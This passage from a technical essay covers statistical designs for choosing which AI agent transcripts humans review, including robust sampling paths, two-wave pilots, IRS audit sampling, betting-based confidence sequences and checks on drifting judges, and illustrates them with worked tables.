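The first term is uncertainty that no forecast based on the rate can remove, and the second is miscalibration. An organisation that knows only f will usually use f(1 − f) in place of their sum. In the low band of case B this gives 0.0001, but the true figure is 0.005. Because the score is overconfident, the transcripts with the most misleading forecasts also get the smallest chance of a review that could correct them.

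In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) deal with this by setting a minimum chance of selection. Their method chooses one case at a time from those not yet reviewed, and each of these must have at least a fixed fraction of the chance it would have under uniform sampling. The standard variance estimate was still sometimes too small when budgets were limited, so they add a correction that widens the confidence interval. In experiments on eight datasets, the method nearly always beat an older one that must accept or skip each case as it arrives. Results against simpler methods, including uniform sampling with corrected predictions, were mixed.

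### Robust sampling

Assigning a fixed share of reviews uniformly at random protects against bad scores, but it wastes reviews when the scores are good. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, instead use data to decide how much to trust the scores.

They start with two sets of inclusion probabilities, one based on scores and one uniform, and draw a path between them on which the expected number of reviews stays the same. A weight from 0 to 1 sets the position on the path, where 0 means that the scores decide everything and 1 means uniform sampling. The linear path averages the two probabilities, so it is the mixture described above. The geometric path multiplies powers of them, which makes each transcript's chance proportional to

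score-based probability^(1 − weight) × uniform probability^weight.

When the score-based probabilities are proportional to risk, the halfway point of the geometric path is the square-root rule. The table lists the standard errors along both paths in the worked case, calculated from the claimed rates.

| Weight on uniform sampling | Linear path, case A | Linear path, case B | Geometric path, case A | Geometric path, case B |
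|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 840 | 1,870 | 840 | 1,870 |
| 0.25 | 276 | 581 | 403 | 883 |
| 0.5 | 219 | 425 | 236 | 488 |
| 0.75 | 208 | 358 | 205 | 353 |
| 1 | 292 | 342 | 292 | 342 |

The second step is to fit an error function that estimates each case's squared forecast error. Li and colleagues fit it on past data or on a first batch of labels that counts against the budget. They then try many weights and choose the one that minimises the sum across cases of estimated squared error divided by inclusion probability. This is the same quantity that led to the square-root rule.

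The error function can be wrong too, so the third step prepares for the worst case. It supposes that an adversary may change the estimated squared errors, as long as the changes, squared and added up, don't exceed c². For each weight, the method calculates the variance under the most damaging change, then picks the weight for which this is smallest. The adversary does the most harm by adding error where inclusion probabilities are low. The worst case therefore adds a penalty of

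c × √(sum over all transcripts of 1/π²)

to the original sum. For a given budget, this penalty is smallest when all the probabilities are equal, so a larger c pushes the design towards uniform sampling. Li and colleagues set c by cross-validation, which means testing several values on labels held back from the fitting.

If the organisation in the worked case used the claimed rates as its error function and skipped the third step, it would get the square-root rule and a standard error of 488 in case B. Suppose it instead allows that the low band's true rate could be 0.5%. Each of the 90,000 estimates could then be off by 0.0049, so c is √90,000 × 0.0049, or 1.47. Searching the geometric path in steps of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.8 and about 373, 108 and 19 reviews. The standard error is 212 in case A and 343 in case B, so the design keeps most of the possible gain in case A and loses almost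 nothing in case B.

#### The experiments

Li and colleagues compared uniform, score-based and robust sampling on survey data from after the 2020 US presidential election. They estimated how many people approved of Joe Biden's political messaging, using a small neural network to predict each person's answer. They judged each method by its effective sample size, which is the number of labels uniform sampling would need for the same precision. Score-based sampling did much worse than uniform sampling when there were few labels for fitting the error function, but overtook it as the number of labels grew. The robust method was never worse than either, and its weight on uniform sampling fell as the error estimates improved.

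Census data on age and income gave similar results. In three further tests, GPT-4o labelled texts for political bias, politeness or misinformation and stated its confidence. Sampling in proportion to one minus that confidence often produced wide intervals, because the model's overconfidence gave some texts a tiny chance of selection. The robust method was essentially never worse than the alternatives and sometimes much better.

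In an artificial example with a budget of 1,400 labels, the error function was deliberately too low in one region and too high elsewhere. Score-based sampling had an effective sample size of 1,213, which was 13% lower than uniform sampling, while the robust method had 1,491, which was 6.5% higher.

#### How far the guarantee reaches

The proof that robust sampling is at least as good as both alternatives applies only as the amount of data grows without limit. It also requires the estimated weight to approach the best one, which normally requires the fitted error function to approach the true errors. For smaller samples, Li and colleagues rely on their experiments. They warn that a poorly chosen limit on the adversary can put the design too close to uniform sampling or too far from it.

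These conditions are hard to meet when problems are rare. In case A, a pilot would seldom find a problem in the low band, so an error function fitted to it would usually give no reason to distrust the score. Cross-validation wouldn't help, because the held-back labels would contain no low-band problems either. The outcomes in the experiments were far more common than 1 in 200. An organisation looking for rare problems should therefore choose c by judgement, from the highest low-band rate it considers plausible, as in the calculation above.

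The geometric path also doesn't guarantee every transcript a minimum chance of review. A transcript with a score of exactly zero has no chance of review at any weight below 1, so the organisation must first raise such scores to a small positive value. The linear path guarantees a minimum chance at every weight above 0, and its bound on the variance holds without learning anything from the data. It did slightly worse than the geometric path in the survey experiments, but it is still a reasonable choice for an organisation that has had little chance to test its scores.

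Li and colleagues decide independently whether to review each case, so they meet the budget only on average. With an expected 500 reviews, the actual number could easily be 20 higher or lower. Fixing the number of reviews in each band avoids this variation.

### A replay on grant records

The closest test of selection by both stakes and predicted error uses data from tax filings. *Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) estimates how much money US foundations and charities gave to universities for research. It is a single-author preprint about short grant descriptions, not agent transcripts, but the problem has a similar structure. A classifier and three language models read all 121,070 descriptions, people could read only 651, and a mistake matters more when a description covers more money.

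Koomullil's main design reviews each description with probability proportional to the dollars it represents times √(f(1 − f)), where f is the forecast probability that the description names research. This is exposure times the square root of risk, in the form that corrected estimation requires. To test the design, Koomullil hid the human labels, used each design to choose which ones to reveal, and measured the typical error of the estimated total over many repetitions. The table shows these errors with 100 labels, in billions of dollars. Every design in it uses the revealed labels to correct the forecasts.

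| Selection of descriptions | Error with calibrated forecasts | Error with uncalibrated forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.27 | 1.06 |
| By dollars | 0.32 | 1.31 |
| By dollars times predicted error | 0.16 | 2.39 |
| Half by dollars times predicted error, half by dollars | 0.21 | 1.41 |
| Half by dollars times predicted error, half uniform | 0.20 | 1.16 |

The two columns come from pools of different sizes, so only comparisons within a column are fair. Selecting by dollars times predicted error halves the error of selecting by dollars alone when the forecasts are calibrated, but nearly doubles it when they are not. The uncalibrated forecasts came from a model that combined the machine readings without any human labels, and most of them were close to 0 or 1. The design therefore rarely drew descriptions that the machines had confidently misread, and the few it drew had huge weights. Mixing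 in another kind of selection removed most of the loss in accuracy.

Uniform selection does slightly better than selection by dollars in both columns, but this isn't evidence against sampling by exposure, because the 651 descriptions had already been sampled largely by dollars. The amounts they represent are therefore much more even than in the full set.

Without a floor, intervals that should have contained the true total 95% of the time did so only 91% of the time with calibrated forecasts and 150 labels. With uncalibrated forecasts, they contained it 46% to 92% of the time, depending on the budget. A floor raised coverage, but not always to 95%.

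#### When the labels for calibration count too

The calibrated forecasts in that comparison had an advantage because they came from a separate set of human labels that didn't count against the 100. Koomullil therefore also tested a two-phase design in which every label counts. It draws the first 25 descriptions by dollars and uses their labels to calibrate the forecasts, then draws the other 75, half by dollars times predicted error and half by dollars alone. The final estimate adds up the labels from the first phase, the forecasts for the remaining descriptions, and a correction from the second phase.

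The typical error was $1.36 billion, 42% lower than the $2.35 billion when all 100 descriptions were drawn by dollar amount and no forecasts were used. With 200 labels, the reduction was 51%. Recalibrating after each of four batches and averaging the estimates lowered the error at 100 labels further, to $1.25 billion. With 50 labels, however, that version's intervals contained the true total only 88% of the time.

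The size of the gain depends on the calibration setting and the human labels. The reduction fell to 4% with a setting that strongly limited how much the forecasts adapted to the first 25 labels. The original labels came from three people who read all 651 descriptions and then settled their disagreements together. When Koomullil instead used one person's labels or the majority's, along with the calibration setting selected by the design, the reduction was between 9% and 36%.

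The totals also differed by up to $3.93 billion depending on whose labels were used, more than the $1.43 billion width of the 95% sampling interval. If an organisation improves how it selects transcripts but has unclear criteria for what counts as a problem, disagreement between its reviewers could likewise exceed the sampling error.

Another test is relevant to pipelines that let a monitor clear most transcripts. Koomullil accepted every machine label that met a rule for reliability, then used the human labels on the rest. At the looser of two settings, the rule accepted 98% of the dollars, and about 2.6% of those dollars were mislabeled. The resulting intervals contained the true total at most 8% of the time, because they were calculated as if the accepted labels were all correct.

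Calibrating from so few labels is much harder when problems are rare. Research accounts for about 13% of the dollars, so a first phase of 25 descriptions will usually contain a few positive examples. In case A, by contrast, a first phase of 125 random reviews would find no problems 55% of the time. The 42% reduction is therefore good evidence for combining stakes with calibrated forecasts, but it can't be used to predict how much an organisation would save on agent transcripts.

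### The designs compared

The table below compares the designs for 500 reviews in the worked case. Sampling in proportion to risk is less precise and finds fewer problems than combining the highest scores with random reviews. The square-root rule and Neyman allocation based on the claimed rates perform almost identically, and both do badly in case B.

The mixture with three-quarters of the budget spent uniformly and the geometric path with a weight of 0.8 both give good estimates in cases A and B without requiring the true rates. The mixture finds more problems, while the geometric path is slightly more precise in case B. Compared with the allocation that requires knowing case A's true rates, the mixture is nearly as precise in case A and more precise in case B. These two settings look good partly because both cases were available for comparison, so somewhat different values could work better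 for another pool.

| Design | Reviews in low, middle, high band | Standard error, case A | Standard error, case B | Problems found, A | Problems found, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first | 0, 0, 500 | No estimate | No estimate | 100 | 25 |
| 400 highest scores, 100 random from the rest | Varies | 622 | 751 | 80 | 21 |
| In proportion to risk | 12, 231, 257 | 840 | 1,870 | 56 | 15 |
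| Equal numbers per band | 167, 167, 166 | 243 | 496 | 37 | 11 |
| Half uniform, half in proportion to risk | 231, 138, 131 | 219 | 425 | 29 | 9 |
| Square-root rule, claimed rates | 172, 243, 85 | 236 | 488 | 22 | 8 |
| Neyman, claimed rates | 176, 246, 78 | 233 | 483 | 21 | 7 |
| Three-quarters uniform, one-quarter in proportion to risk | 340, 92, 68 | 208 | 358 | 16 | 6 |
| Geometric path, weight 0.8 | 373, 108, 19 | 212 | 343 | 6 | 4 |
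| Rough compromise | 400, 80, 20 | 219 | 336 | 6 | 4 |
| Proportional to band size | 450, 45, 5 | 292 | 342 | 2 | 3 |
| Random sample | Varies | 306 | 342 | 2 | 3 |
| In proportion to exposure | Varies | 670 | 750 | 2 | 3 |
| Neyman, true rates of case A | 316, 140, 44 | 201 | 367 | 12 | 5 |
| Neyman, true rates of case B | 425, 60, 15 | 237 | 334 | 5 | 3 |

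## Reviewing in waves and deciding when to stop

Every design compared so far fixes its plan for all 500 reviews before anyone sees a verdict. An organisation can instead review some transcripts first and use the results to plan the rest. Early verdicts can reveal a bad score, but they can also distort the selection if the organisation reacts to them badly.

### A pilot and a second wave

Suppose the organisation in the worked case uses 150 reviews for a pilot and 350 for a second wave. Before the pilot, it fixes the risk bands, the rule for planning the second wave and the weights for combining the two waves. In this example, the rule depends on whether reviewers find at least five problems in the 40 pilot reviews from the high band.

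| Risk band | Pilot | Second wave if the high band has five or more findings | Second wave if it has fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 | 200 | 300 |
| Middle | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| High | 40 | 100 | 10 |

In case A, the high band passes this test 92% of the time. The estimated total then has a standard error of about 224, and reviewers find about 30 problems. In case B, the high band fails the test 95% of the time. The standard error is then about 355, and reviewers find about five problems. Spending half the budget on uniform sampling and half on sampling in proportion to risk does equally well in case A, but its standard error in case B is 425. Spending three-quarters on uniform sampling does equally well in case B, but reviewers find only 16 problems in case A. With a pilot, the organisation can usually pick the plan that suits the case.

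The pilot is much less informative about the low band, where 80 reviews together find nothing 92% of the time in case A and 67% in case B. The rule therefore doesn't use those verdicts, and both plans include at least 200 more low-band reviews.

Each wave produces its own estimate of the total. The second wave draws only from transcripts the pilot did not cover, so the organisation calculates the second estimate by adding the pilot's findings to the second wave's weighted total. The final estimate is 30% of the pilot's estimate plus 70% of the second wave's. This combined estimate is unbiased because the second wave's estimate averages to the true total whatever the pilot found.

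A pilot that wasn't a proper random sample can represent only the transcripts read in it. Karasan (2026), in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, used a language model to find statements about current AI use among 26,279 passages from company filings. An annotator first read 200 passages, chosen to include many that the model had probably missed. The next 800 were drawn at random within 150 groups, with recorded probabilities, and only these represented the unread passages. Treating the pilot this way in the worked case would raise the standard errors to about 272 and 399.

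The organisation must record the selection probabilities for each wave before it sees that wave's verdicts. Suppose one problem is found among 200 low-band reviews and counts as 450 problems in that wave's estimate. Without that record, someone who finds that number implausible could move the transcript to a new band of 1,000 "unusual" runs, ten of which had been reviewed, and the same problem would count as 100.

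Plans can also change after every verdict. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) give every item the same chance of human labelling until they have at least 30 labels. After that, an item's chance depends on earlier labels and on a language model's assessment of the item, but never on the item's own label, and it never falls below a minimum. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, their method needed about 870 labels to reach a set precision, compared with 1,100 for the best competing method. Thirty labels would be far too few in case A, where they would include no problems 87% of the time. When problems are rare, the uniform phase should last until reviewers have found several.

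Even when outcomes are common, having to learn the allocation can cancel its benefit. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* simulates a two-wave rule that uses a pilot wave to estimate how much verdicts vary. With 20,000 agent runs, the rule's variance was 7.6% above that of the ideal allocation, compared with 7.7% for uniform sampling. With 500,000 runs, the rule's variance was 1.8% above the ideal.

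### Starved bands and self-confirming scores

Suppose an organisation reviews 50 low-band transcripts and reviews 300 more only if it finds a problem. It then uses the share of reviewed transcripts with problems to estimate how many problem transcripts the band contains. In case B, the true number is 450. The organisation finds no problems in the first 50 reviews 78% of the time, and so estimates zero. The rest of the time, its estimate averages about 676. Over all possible samples, the average estimate is about 150.

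The bias arises because the organisation adds reviews only to bands that look dangerous at first. If a band looks more dangerous than it is by chance, the extra reviews improve its estimate, but if it looks safer than it is, the mistake remains. Giving every band some reviews in each wave, and calculating each wave's estimate separately, removes this bias.

Retraining a score on the runs it selected has the same flaw. Suppose two tools each lead to problems in 1% of runs, and reviewers examine 50 runs with each. About 48% of the time, they would find problems with exactly one of the tools. A score trained on those verdicts would rate the other tool as safe. If the organisation then reviewed only the highest-scoring runs, it would get no more verdicts on that tool, and verification bias would hide the mistake.

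An organisation can train a score on every verdict it has, but it should test the score only on randomly selected transcripts left out of training. Karasan used all 1,000 annotations to refine the model's instructions and warns that the model's measured accuracy is therefore probably too high.

### One selection for two aims

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs separate audits to collect unpaid tax and to estimate how much tax goes unpaid in total, which it recently put at $441 billion. For the estimate, it audits a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, which also provides the data for a risk model. Other audits target high-risk returns, but the IRS doesn't use their results for the estimate or the model.

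*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, a collaboration between university researchers and the IRS, tests whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. Its method, adaptive bin sampling, has these steps each year:

1. A model predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would bring in.
2. A fixed share of the audits, 80% in the best settings, goes to the returns with the highest predictions.
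3. The method groups the other returns into bins with similar predictions. A setting determines how strongly the remaining audits favour high predictions.
4. For each remaining audit, it draws a bin, with better odds for bins with higher predictions, and then a random return from that bin. A minimum probability keeps any bin from being neglected.
5. Inverse-probability weighting gives the estimate for all returns, and the model trains on the new results.

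Each return's inclusion probability is m × b / N_b, where m is the number of random audits, b is the chance of drawing the return's bin, and N_b is the number of returns in that bin. These probabilities stay fixed until the year's selection is complete. Methods that don't fix them can make weighting impossible. Thompson sampling, for example, selects items using random draws from the model's uncertainty. In a test on census data, 1,000 simulated selections per step left about 75% of the estimated inclusion probabilities at zero.

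The researchers replayed random IRS audits from 2006 to 2014. Each method could choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns a year. Results arrived a year late, so the first two years' selections were entirely random. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

| Selection and estimate | Extra tax found | Bias of estimate | Typical error of estimate | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions first, model estimate | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 21.5% | 36.5% |
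| 10% random, model estimate | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 10.5% | 38.3% |
| 10% random, estimate from those audits only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 40.8% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bins, favouring revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 34.2% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bins, favouring precision | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 26.8% | 38.3% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 13.1% | 53.1% |

Adaptive bin sampling nearly eliminated the bias and found about 5–7% less tax than auditing the highest predictions first, a difference within the experiment's uncertainty. But its estimate for a single year was usually less accurate than the biased one. The method made only 120 random audits a year and didn't use earlier years' results in its estimates. The most accurate estimates came from a model trained with 10% random audits. The researchers still reject such estimates for many public uses, because the bias isn't guaranteed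 to stay small.

Auditing the returns with the highest predictions first found the most tax here, so it didn't trap the model in its early mistakes. The researchers suggest that noisy predictions and yearly changes in the returns led the model to audit a varied set. Training only on the random audits reduced the tax found by $1.3 million to $6.2 million, so the targeted audits were useful training data.

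Nearly half of the random tax audits found at least $200, and the budget covered about 5% of the returns. When only one agent transcript in 200 has a problem and reviewers see 0.5% of the pool, accidental variety in what they review is much less likely to reveal what the score misses.

### Why repeated checks inflate error

An organisation that reviews in waves will want to check after each wave whether it can stop, but an ordinary 95% limit has the stated error rate only if the organisation chooses the sample size in advance and calculates the limit once.

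Suppose a team plans to give an agent wider access as soon as the ordinary upper limit on the problem rate falls below 1%, and checks the limit after every random review. The limit falls below 1% after 299 reviews with no problems or 473 reviews with at most one. If the true rate is exactly 1%, each of these results has about a 5% chance on its own, but the chance that at least one of them occurs is 7.6%. Extending the budget to 628 reviews, when two problems would still be acceptable, raises that chance to 9.3% because it gives the team another opportunity to stop on a lucky result.

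The error becomes much larger over a long series of checks. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* simulates 200 streams of agent runs and recalculates an ordinary 95% interval after each run, up to 3,000 runs. Only 53.5% of the streams had the true success rate inside every interval.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals designed for repeated checks. With at least 95% probability, every interval in the series contains the true value, so the organisation can stop at any time and for any reason. In the same simulation, this held in 99.5% of the streams. The disadvantage is wider intervals.

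### A confidence sequence built from bets

One way to build a confidence sequence is with imaginary bets. Suppose someone claims that 1% of the pool has problems. A player who thinks the rate is lower starts with $1 and, before each random review, bets half their money that the transcript will be clean. At fair odds, a clean transcript wins 1/99 of the stake and a problem loses the stake, so the player's money grows by about 0.5% with each clean review and halves with each problem.

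If the claim is true, the game is fair, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the player reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. A player who reaches $20 can therefore reject the claim with 95% confidence. Reaching $20 takes 595 clean reviews in a row, or 733 clean reviews and one problem. A player who bet everything each time would need only 299 clean reviews, but would lose all the money at the first problem.

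The organisation plays a separate betting game against each possible problem rate, and the confidence sequence is the set of rates it hasn't yet rejected. If it bets half its money each time and the first 500 reviews are clean, the upper limit is about 1,190 problem transcripts. An ordinary confidence limit would be 600, but it is valid for only one check.

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* extends this method to audits in which items have different values and different chances of selection. The aim is to estimate what fraction of the total recorded value is wrong. After each audit, the player's money changes by the factor

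1 + λ × (Z − μ).

Z is the item's share of the total value, times the fraction of the item that is wrong, divided by its chance of being drawn. μ is what Z should average if the claimed fraction is right, after subtracting the errors already found. λ sets the size and direction of the bet. The player must choose it before seeing the verdict and keep it small enough that no verdict can put them in debt. The paper's rule makes the bet larger when earlier results have consistently pointed in one direction.

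Auditors can also examine items in batches and update the bets after each batch, so the method suits reviews in waves. They can tighten the intervals without auditing more items, because the true total can't be less than the errors already found and can't be more than those errors plus everything still unaudited.

### What to draw next

The best design would draw each item with probability proportional to its value times its true error. Z would then be the same for every item, so the results would have no random variation. Nobody knows the true errors in advance, so the paper tests two substitutes. One draws items in proportion to value, as in monetary unit sampling, and the other in proportion to value times a risk score.

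In simulated audits of 200 transactions, the researchers counted how many they had to audit to get a 95% interval no wider than five percentage points. Uniform sampling without the free tightening required auditing nearly all of them. Sampling by value required noticeably fewer, especially when a few transactions held most of the value. Using the score as well reduced the number further, but in that test every score was within 10% of the true error.

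Using the score safely requires that accuracy. The ratio of score to true error must stay within a known range for every item, because the player needs to know the worst possible loss before betting. Even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee this, since a calibrated score of 20% is five times too low for each problem transcript that receives it and infinitely too high for each harmless one. The simulations avoided this difficulty because every transaction had at least a small error.

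In the worked case, if transcripts were drawn in proportion to their claimed rates, a problem from the low band would give a Z of about 39, while Z can't exceed 1 with uniform draws. Proportional draws would therefore require bets about 39 times smaller. Even with the largest safe bets, 500 clean reviews would give an upper limit of about 23,000 problem transcripts, compared with 600 for the same strategy with uniform draws.

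A score of unknown quality can still help if it adjusts the results without affecting the selection. The paper does this with control variates, replacing Z with

Z + β × (score of the drawn item − average score expected from the draw).

The part in brackets averages zero, so the adjustment adds no bias. The method estimates β from earlier audits. If higher scores came with larger errors in those audits, β is negative and cancels some of the random variation. If the scores were unrelated to the errors, β stays near zero, so the score has little effect.

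One test of this mixed the true errors with random noise to create scores of varying quality. The savings were large when the scores were mostly true error and shrank towards zero when they were mostly noise. A test on house sales with invented errors also showed larger savings when the correlation between score and error was 0.82 than when it was 0.71. The risk bands in the worked case are much weaker predictors, so the savings there would be small. There is also little basis for estimating β until reviewers have found some problems.

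Later papers apply similar methods to machine learning. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses predictions to choose which labels in a dataset to verify, and its method typically needed substantially fewer checks than other methods that allow stopping at any time. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) chooses benchmark questions to narrow the confidence sequence for one model's accuracy.

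A confidence sequence requires that the quantity being estimated doesn't change during the review. This holds for a fixed pool of transcripts, but not for a stream of new runs if the developer updates the agent partway through. The organisation should then start a new sequence.

### Old labels and new trajectories

A judge's accuracy on one agent's transcripts may not hold for the next agent's, so measuring it only once to save reviews is risky. The Rogan-Gladen correction is often used this way, with a single sensitivity and specificity for all transcripts. It fails if the judge's accuracy depends on the trajectory (the sequence of steps an agent takes) and a new agent produces different trajectories.

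*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* cites an earlier analysis of real web agents, in which three language-model judges recognised 84–88% of successes in the shortest third of trajectories but only 18–48% in the longest third. The researchers did not rerun that analysis, and it doesn't prove that length caused the decline.

The paper's simulations divide agent runs into 48 groups by length, type of task and number of tool calls. Human labels on old runs show how accurate the judge is in each group, and the method uses a pooled figure for groups with too few labels. The table shows how far, on average, the estimated success rate of a new agent was from the true rate.

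| Old labels | New runs in groups with enough old labels | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 21% | 18.8 percentage points |
| 1,200 | 42% | 15.8 |
| 2,400 | 64% | 11.9 |
| 4,800 | 80% | 7.7 |

When people instead labelled a random 12% of the new agent's runs and used those labels to correct the predictions, the average error was about 2 percentage points. In a separate simulation, the single correction never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts, even though the judge's average accuracy on the old runs was known exactly.

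These results are good evidence against relying on old labels alone, but they don't show that using fresh labels takes less reviewing. The paper doesn't report how many new runs there were, so 12% of them could be more than 600 labels. In the worked case, 12% would be 12,000 reviews. The data were also partly artificial, and success is much more common than the problems in case A.

An organisation that can afford only 500 reviews should still spend some of them on random transcripts from each new agent. It should also remeasure the sensitivity of its costly review when runs become longer.

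### Signs that a review programme is failing

A single finding may dominate the estimate. In the two-wave plan for case A, a problem found in the second wave's low-band sample adds about 315 to the final total, while one found in the high band adds about 7. Karasan's study had a milder version of this problem. The model missed an estimated 43% of the passages about current AI use, mostly in a group of 22,703 passages that it had confidently rejected. The annotator read only 350 of that group, so each missed passage found there counted as about 65 on average.

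When a review finds a problem in a low-band transcript, the organisation should first confirm it with a different method, because false alarms easily outnumber real problems in that band. If the problem is confirmed, it must stay in the estimate at full weight, since dropping surprising results would bias the total downwards. The organisation can search for similar transcripts to contain the damage, but it should leave any problems found that way out of the weighted estimate. The next wave should include more low-band reviews.

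The organisation can detect extreme weights before any review by calculating the effective number of reviews, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. This is about 15 out of 500 for sampling in proportion to the claimed risk, and about 469 for the rough compromise of 400, 80 and 20 reviews. If the number is very low, the organisation should raise the floor before drawing the sample. Capping the weights afterwards makes the estimate steadier but biased, so the organisation should set any cap in advance and report it.

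A band's measured problem rate can change between waves by chance. If the pilot finds 8 problems in 40 high-band reviews and the second wave finds 10 in 100, the measured rate has halved, but chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten. When both waves come from one fixed pool and the scores haven't changed, the band's true rate is the same in both, so a difference too large to attribute to chance suggests that the reviewers have changed their standards or that the draws weren't random.

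The agent, its tasks or the scoring software may also have changed between months. The organisation should report the months separately, run a new pilot and stop using the old rates to plan reviews. Rescoring some old transcripts with the current software can show whether it now scores them differently.

Disagreement between reviewers can make an estimate unreliable even when the sample is well drawn. Karasan replaced the annotations of 300 passages with an alternative corrected version, and the estimated share fell from 16.5% to 15.7%. That drop is well within the sampling error, but the two versions weren't independent, so separate annotators may differ more than this. In Koomullil's study of grant records, the choice of labels mattered more than the sampling error.

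When reviewers start to disagree often, the organisation should pause new reviews and settle what counts as a problem, using disputed transcripts as examples. Reviewers should then apply the new definition to all the earlier transcripts, or to a random sample drawn with known probabilities. Rechecking only the surprising verdicts would correct mistakes in one direction and leave the others in place. If reviewers still can't agree, the organisation should publish an estimate for each interpretation of the definition.
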